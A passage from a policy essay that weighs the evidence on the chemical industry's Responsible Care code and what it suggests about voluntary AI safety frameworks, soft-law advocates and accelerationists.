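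They attributed the result to opportunism. If nobody can tell which members follow the code, a poor performer can join to share its reputation without doing the work, as some websites did with TRUSTe's seal. They proposed sanctions by "informed outsiders". They compared Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's self-regulation, which the scholar Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing accident risk. The nuclear industry's association had twice shown the federal regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, but they compete much harder, and no federal regulator has similar power over them.

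### Replies and later studies

King and Lenox acknowledged that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start, and that the study's statistical models explained only a small part of the variation. EPA (2016) also notes that every polluter faces the threat of regulation, so differences between participants and others should fade with time. A code that everyone imitated would therefore look useless in any comparison of members and non-members. The same review describes the evidence on federal voluntary programmes as mixed.

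The industry replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later acknowledged in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, after some initial resistance, the industry had introduced outside verification and a system for disciplining members. He added that his newer research suggested a positive effect.

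Later studies with better methods found mixed results. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and corrected for the fact that firms choose whether to join. They found that the code raised pollution at members' plants by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that taking part reduced the likelihood of accidents by 69.3%, or about three accidents a year per 100 plants. With a second method, the estimated reduction was less than a quarter as large.

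Both results may be right. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and draws news coverage, while routine emissions mostly harm other people and attract little attention. A code that helps companies do what is already in their interest could reduce accidents without reducing pollution. If this explanation is correct, voluntary AI frameworks should work better at preventing theft of a company's own models than at preventing harm that its customers do to other people.

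Protecting the industry's reputation also benefited the members. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others less after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. King reports that Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern. So during the 1990s, the code seems to have reassured the public about companies that were cleaning up more slowly than their competitors.

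Later evidence on outside verification is discouraging for anyone who hopes audits will solve the problem. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on the emissions of facilities in Responsible Care. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found that the certification that became mandatory in 2005 had no significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a small effect.

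### Should the commitment survive such evidence?

How much the record matters to supporters of voluntary codes depends on why they support them. Someone who supports the codes because companies have a right to run their own affairs does not need them to work, so the record of Responsible Care does not count against that view. Thierer mostly argues from results. He says that trial and error produces better outcomes than rules made in advance, and someone who believes this about technology has no obvious reason to exempt methods of governing it. If a type of code keeps failing, he should conclude that it does not work.

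A defender of the movement can fairly insist on comparing codes with statutes, because the failure of a code does not show that a statute would have succeeded, and the movement has always claimed only that soft law is better than the alternatives. The same point applies to the AI incidents of 2026. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that those incidents show companies' testing procedures to be dangerously inadequate, and they want policymakers to oversee how companies conduct AI research. They cite a report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of cases of experiments that had gone wrong. The incidents are strong evidence that the companies' own controls failed, but weaker evidence that officials would have designed better ones.

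Another article in Just Security makes the common objection that a voluntary regime cannot bind a developer who does not want to be bound. Responsible Care suggests that joining may not be enough either, because the firms that improved more slowly were all members.

The most useful lesson for the movement may be that King and Lenox could test the code only because a law made factories report their emissions. They remarked that in many industries a study like theirs would be almost impossible. Compulsory reporting let outsiders find out whether a voluntary promise had any effect, without dictating how companies made chemicals or requiring them to get permission. A defender of soft law who cares about results therefore has a reason to accept a similar duty for AI developers, such as the incident reports that SB 53 requires, even while opposing rules about how they build their models.

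### Accelerationists

None of this applies to people who never recommended soft law. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, is the best-known example. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that a long campaign against technology had gone by names including trust and safety, tech ethics, risk management and the precautionary principle. He also argued that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Writers who agree with him are often called accelerationists, because they want technology to advance as fast as possible.

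Andreessen objects to the restraint itself and cares little whether a company or an official imposes it, so he can reject the consistency argument at its first step. As a defender of free markets, he must at most let companies hold back their own products, and he can still tell them they are making a mistake. Anyone who wants to change his mind has to argue about how dangerous the models are.

This group is easy to overcount. According to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a LessWrong post, observers believed for several days in the spring of 2026 that David Sacks, Elon Musk and others had persuaded the president to drop even a voluntary review. The belief may have been wrong, and opposing a government-run review is different from opposing restraint by companies. Musk's company had a safety framework, and in September he signed the Joint Commitment, which Sacks praised.

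Thierer shares Andreessen's dislike of policy driven by fear, and they would probably oppose many of the same bills. But in 2023 Thierer praised Anthropic's red-teaming and asked the industry to do more of it, so he can't dismiss a safety framework just because it restrains the company that wrote it.
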